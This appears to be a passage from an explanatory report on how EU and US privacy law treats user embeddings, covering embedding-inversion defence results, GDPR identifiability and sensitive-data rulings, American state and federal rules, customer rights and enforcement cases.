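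A test of shadow queries used vec2text, the attack that reconstructs text from embeddings, on ten collections of documents cut to 32 tokens. The score measures word overlap between the reconstruction and the original, and 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.91 without protection, 0.40 with random noise and 0.27 with shadow queries. The score with shadow queries rose to 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked and tried to combine several decoys. Search quality changed little in most collections.

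A low score can still leave the topic exposed. If a medical note produces the decoy "How should I store insulin?", an attacker who recovers only the question still learns something important. The method also needs text to invent questions from, and a behavioural vector has none. A company could instead store a separate vector for each of Maria's habits, but an attacker who obtained one would still learn about that habit.

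## What does the law require of those who hold or share user embeddings?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law written specifically for user embeddings, so companies have to work out which general legal definitions apply to a list of numbers. Two companies that hold the same file can have different duties. Suppose a retailer computes an embedding for each customer, replaces the names with random codes, and sends the file to a vendor whose language model writes personalised product advice.

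### Is the vector personal data in the EU?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A customer's vector relates to her because the encoder computed it from her purchases. Whether she is identifiable depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify her, given the cost, time and technology required. Singling her out from other customers can be enough, even if nobody learns her name.

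Regulators and companies long disagreed about whose means of identifying people count. The retailer can match the codes to names, but the vendor may not be able to. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Deloitte had no access to the registration data that identified the commenters, as Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution*.

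The Court held that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments could be personal data for the agency but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. The agency still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them at the time. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but these closely follow the GDPR, so our retailer also has to disclose that it shares data with the vendor, even if the vendor can't identify anyone.

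The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had taken a stricter position in its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), treating coded data as personal if anyone could link them back to a person. It was still working on those guidelines in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's July draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follows the Court in deciding separately for each holder whether the data are personal. The consultation on that draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

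For the retailer's file, the draft leads to these results:

| What the vendor does | Whose ability to identify customers counts | Status of the vectors for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on the retailer's behalf | The retailer's | Personal data |
| Pursues its own purposes and uses the codes to recognise customers | The vendor's | Personal data |
| Pursues its own purposes and receives no codes | The vendor's | Possibly anonymous |
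| Is likely to pass the vectors to a firm that may be able to identify customers | The other firm's as well | Personal data |

The rule in the first row would cover most ordinary cloud contracts. The EDPB derives it from the purpose of the GDPR, since a company could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing its work. Vendors may contest the rule because Deloitte was also working under contract for the agency that sent the data.

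The second row matters most for personalisation. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising firm that receives only pseudonyms and browsing records. The firm uses the pseudonyms to recognise visitors and choose adverts for them, which makes those visitors identifiable to the firm. A vendor does much the same when it conditions a model on a returning customer's embedding, because the model then treats her differently from other customers. It is hard to see how a vendor could do this with anonymous data.

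The EDPB accepts contract terms that forbid the vendor to re-identify customers, but only as an addition to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore the terms. It also cautions against relying on a company's lack of motivation to identify people.

If the vendor receives no codes, the draft provides three tests. The data are anonymous if they pass all three and need further analysis if they fail any.

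- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values belongs to only one person. A file of dense vectors will almost always fail, since two customers rarely have exactly the same 256 numbers.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same person. The result depends on what else the vendor could obtain, and on how stable people's behaviour is.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular person that relies on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests.

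A company can check the last of these by removing one person's record from the original data, producing the file again, and seeing whether the same conclusion still follows. If it removes Ana's film ratings, her vector disappears, so a reliable prediction of her age from that vector would fail the test. The general pattern that horror fans tend to be under 30 would remain without her, so a retailer could probably share that pattern more safely than the vectors it was learned from.

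The draft sets no minimum accuracy for these attacks, but a result has to be reliable enough to distinguish people and treat them differently. If an attack succeeds against even one identifiable customer, the whole file can count as personal data unless the company handles that customer's record separately. A retailer that tests only typical customers could miss such a customer, because an embedding computed from a single purchase may reveal the item.

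A model trained on the vectors needs its own assessment. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from the model or that queries could produce it, even by accident. The email service that Xie and colleagues tested would probably not qualify as anonymous, because its soft tokens made the model reproduce a word planted in one user's replies.

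In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one company merely because another could identify the person. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected that the change would significantly narrow the definition and go further than the Court had, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026).

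EU governments then rejected the new definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data. Under a compromise text from September, such data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The proposal has not changed the law. When governments agreed their position, the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, so final negotiations could not begin.

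### Is a trait sensitive before anyone has inferred it?

The GDPR prohibits using data that reveals ethnicity, political opinions or religion, or data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Purchases and clicks don't usually contain this information explicitly, but the Court of Justice has extended the prohibition to several kinds of indirect evidence.

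Lithuanian law required certain people to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, which might let a reader deduce the person's sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data.

In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court applied the prohibition to records of visits to websites and apps that can reveal a sensitive trait. It didn't matter whether the information was correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data (C-21/23), even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else.

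These rulings support a broad reading, under which a vector is sensitive if a probe could predict religion or health from it. The trait can be deduced from the vector, and the Court requires neither certainty nor intent. This reading also accounts for the harm that theft could cause, because an attacker who steals the vectors can train a probe even if the retailer never did.

On a narrower reading, the vector becomes sensitive only when somebody infers the trait or intends to. In each of the Court's cases, one readable fact, such as a partner's name or a medicine, pointed to the trait. A vector reveals nothing comparable until somebody trains a classifier on users whose traits are known, and even then the classifier gives only a probability. Almost all behaviour correlates somewhat with health or religion, so the broad reading could require explicit consent for nearly every recommender. In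 its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users, the EDPB accepted that a company does not automatically trigger the prohibition by holding data from which it could infer sensitive traits. The company must avoid making the inference and take measures to prevent it. However, that guidance predates all three rulings.

The narrower reading is more persuasive when the signal is weak. It would be odd to treat a vector as health data because a probe for diabetes does slightly better than chance, or to ignore ethnicity if a probe could identify it almost perfectly. The Court has not said how strong the connection must be. A retailer that has tested its own vectors and found that they reveal a sensitive trait will struggle to argue that it took measures to prevent the inference.

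There is little dispute once somebody attaches a label to a customer. Kozaczuk and colleagues found the automatically generated label "LGBT romantic comedy and drama" misleading, but it could still be sensitive data if a company used it to describe a customer's sexuality, even wrongly. The Meta ruling also held that a mixed set of data counts as sensitive if the company can't separate the sensitive items from the rest. An embedding spreads each trait across many numbers, so if it were found to reveal religion, the entire vector would probably count as sensitive.

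### What do American laws cover?

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so the retailer's duties depend on the state, the type of data and the recipient.

California's Consumer Privacy Act covers information that a business could reasonably link to a consumer or household. It expressly includes inferences used to build a profile of somebody's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. Since January 2025, the Act has also stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information. Embeddings fit this language well, though the Act doesn't name them.

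The retailer could argue that its vectors are deidentified. California law treats data as deidentified only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also publicly commit not to re-identify the data and bind recipients by contract. The codes that let a vendor recognise returning customers would make this argument difficult.

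California gives sensitive information extra protection, but that protection depends more on why the information is used than it does under the broad European reading. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of such information. That right does not apply if the business collects or processes the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the consumer.

California regulations in force since January 2026 also require a business to assess the risks before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses automated technology for certain significant decisions. For activities that began before 2026, businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. Letting the vendor use the vectors for the vendor's own purposes, in return for money or another benefit, would probably count as a sale by the retailer.

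The state's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses already using the technology. They cover decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. People will generally have the right to be notified, to receive an explanation and, with exceptions, to opt out. The rules do not cover product advice or advertising, but they could apply to the same embedding if a lender used it to reject applicants.

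Some states protect health information separately. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. In its guidance, the state attorney general's office gives the example of a retailer that calculated a pregnancy score from shopping data. The score is health data even though the purchases behind it may not be. A company generally needs consent to collect or share such data unless doing so is necessary for something the customer requested, and it needs a signed authorisation to sell the data.

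Nevada's law is narrower. It covers data that a company *uses* to identify somebody's health status, and excludes data about shopping habits that the company doesn't use in this way. A vector from which somebody could predict pregnancy would therefore probably fall outside Nevada's law until a company used it for that purpose. Washington's law also refers to data that a company processes to associate a person with health information, so a vector that hasn't been processed for that purpose might fall outside that law too.

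A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, aims to protect national security. It restricts access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by people and companies linked to them. The rule applies even if the data are anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted.

The rule's thresholds, counted over 12 months, include 10,000 people each for health data and financial data. Financial data covers purchases and payment history linked to a bank account or card. A payment company that sold vectors for 10 million American cardholders to a Chinese marketing firm would struggle to argue that the data were safe because nobody could read them. It could argue that a vector is no longer data about purchases, since the rule doesn't mention embeddings, but that defence would be risky because the rule covers data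 in any format. If the Chinese firm instead provided a service as a vendor, the rule could allow the arrangement under strict security requirements.

In one of the rule's examples, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data and licenses it to customers, including people covered by the restrictions. The Justice Department treats the licence as a prohibited transaction if the company knew or should have known that the chatbot could reproduce its training data when prompted. The same reasoning could apply to a personalised model that revealed its users' records.

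### What can a customer demand?

Under the GDPR, Maria, one of the retailer's customers, can ask for a copy of her personal data, including data the company has inferred. The Court of Justice held in 2023 (C-487/21) that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. An exact copy of her embedding would be faithful, but she would hardly be able to understand a list of 256 numbers.

The retailer could add a description of the themes in Maria's vector, using methods like those of Kozaczuk and colleagues or Tennenholtz and colleagues. These descriptions can be wrong, and producing them could create new sensitive inferences about her. It might be better to give her the vector, the history behind it and an explanation of how the retailer uses it. If an automated decision significantly affects Maria, she can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data.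 The Court ruled in 2025 (C-203/22) that providing a complex formula does not satisfy this right.

California gives Maria a comparable right to see inferences about her. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right covers inferences a business has generated itself, though the business doesn't have to disclose trade secrets. She may not recognise herself in what she receives there either, because neither right specifies how a company should explain an embedding.

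In the EU, Maria can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the retailer must then stop using her data for that purpose. If she objects to other uses that the retailer bases on its legitimate interests, it can continue if it has compelling grounds that override her interests. In California, she can opt out of the sale of her information and of its sharing for advertising based on her activity across different businesses. Opting out wouldn't necessarily stop the retailer from using her vector on its own website.

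The GDPR gives Maria a right to have her personal data erased when, for example, the retailer no longer needs it, she has validly objected to its processing, or the retailer processed it unlawfully. Her vector is personal data for the retailer, so a successful request to erase her whole profile should cover the vector as well as the raw history. The GDPR doesn't specify what should happen to the vector if she asks the retailer to delete only certain purchases, but the retailer would have a weak case for keeping a vector that still reflects them.

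The retailer must normally tell the vendor about the erasure. Maria may have more trouble if she approaches the vendor herself. If the vendor can show that it can't tell which row is hers, the GDPR generally frees it from handling her request unless she supplies information that identifies her. To do that, she would probably need the random code, which only the retailer can give her.

California's ordinary deletion right is narrower, because it covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer. A company could argue that it generated the embedding itself and may keep it. The state's Delete Act partly closes this gap for data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests from a central state website, and under the regulations these requests cover inferences. But a broker needs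 an identifier such as an email address to find the person, so a request could miss an embedding stored without one. Washington's health law gives a broader deletion right that also applies to companies that the business shared the data with.

Regulators disagree about whether the right to erasure also covers a model trained on Maria's vector. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, so requests for erasure can't apply to the models themselves. The EDPB rejected any such general rule in its opinion of December 2024. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase the data concerned or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. A company that deploys somebody else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

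Despite that power, a company doesn't have to retrain after every successful erasure request. If the training was lawful and nobody can recover Maria's data from the model, the model may count as anonymous and fall outside the request. If the model still reveals her data, her case is much stronger, but she would struggle to prove that it does without access to the model or the company's tests.

### Where have regulators acted?

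The closest enforcement case about embeddings involves Everalbum, an American photo-storage company that used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete face embeddings made without users' express consent, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from their photos. A regulator can therefore require a company to delete vectors and models as well as the original files. However, a company holding behavioural vectors could argue that its case is different because face embeddings are designed to recognise people.

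Regulators have also penalised companies for sharing behavioural data that revealed a sensitive trait. Norway's data protection authority fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for disclosing data to advertisers without valid consent. The authority considered a person's use of the app to be sensitive information. The Oslo District Court upheld the fine in 2024. California reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline in 2025. The state alleged, among other things, that Healthline had shared article titles suggesting that a reader had received a particular diagnosis.

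The FTC went further with the data broker Gravy Analytics, alleging that it had unfairly sold inferences about people's health, politics and religion drawn from their movements. It finalised an order against the company in January 2025. All these companies shared readable records or labels with a clear meaning, so no regulator had to decide whether an unlabelled behavioural vector was sensitive because someone else could train a probe on it.
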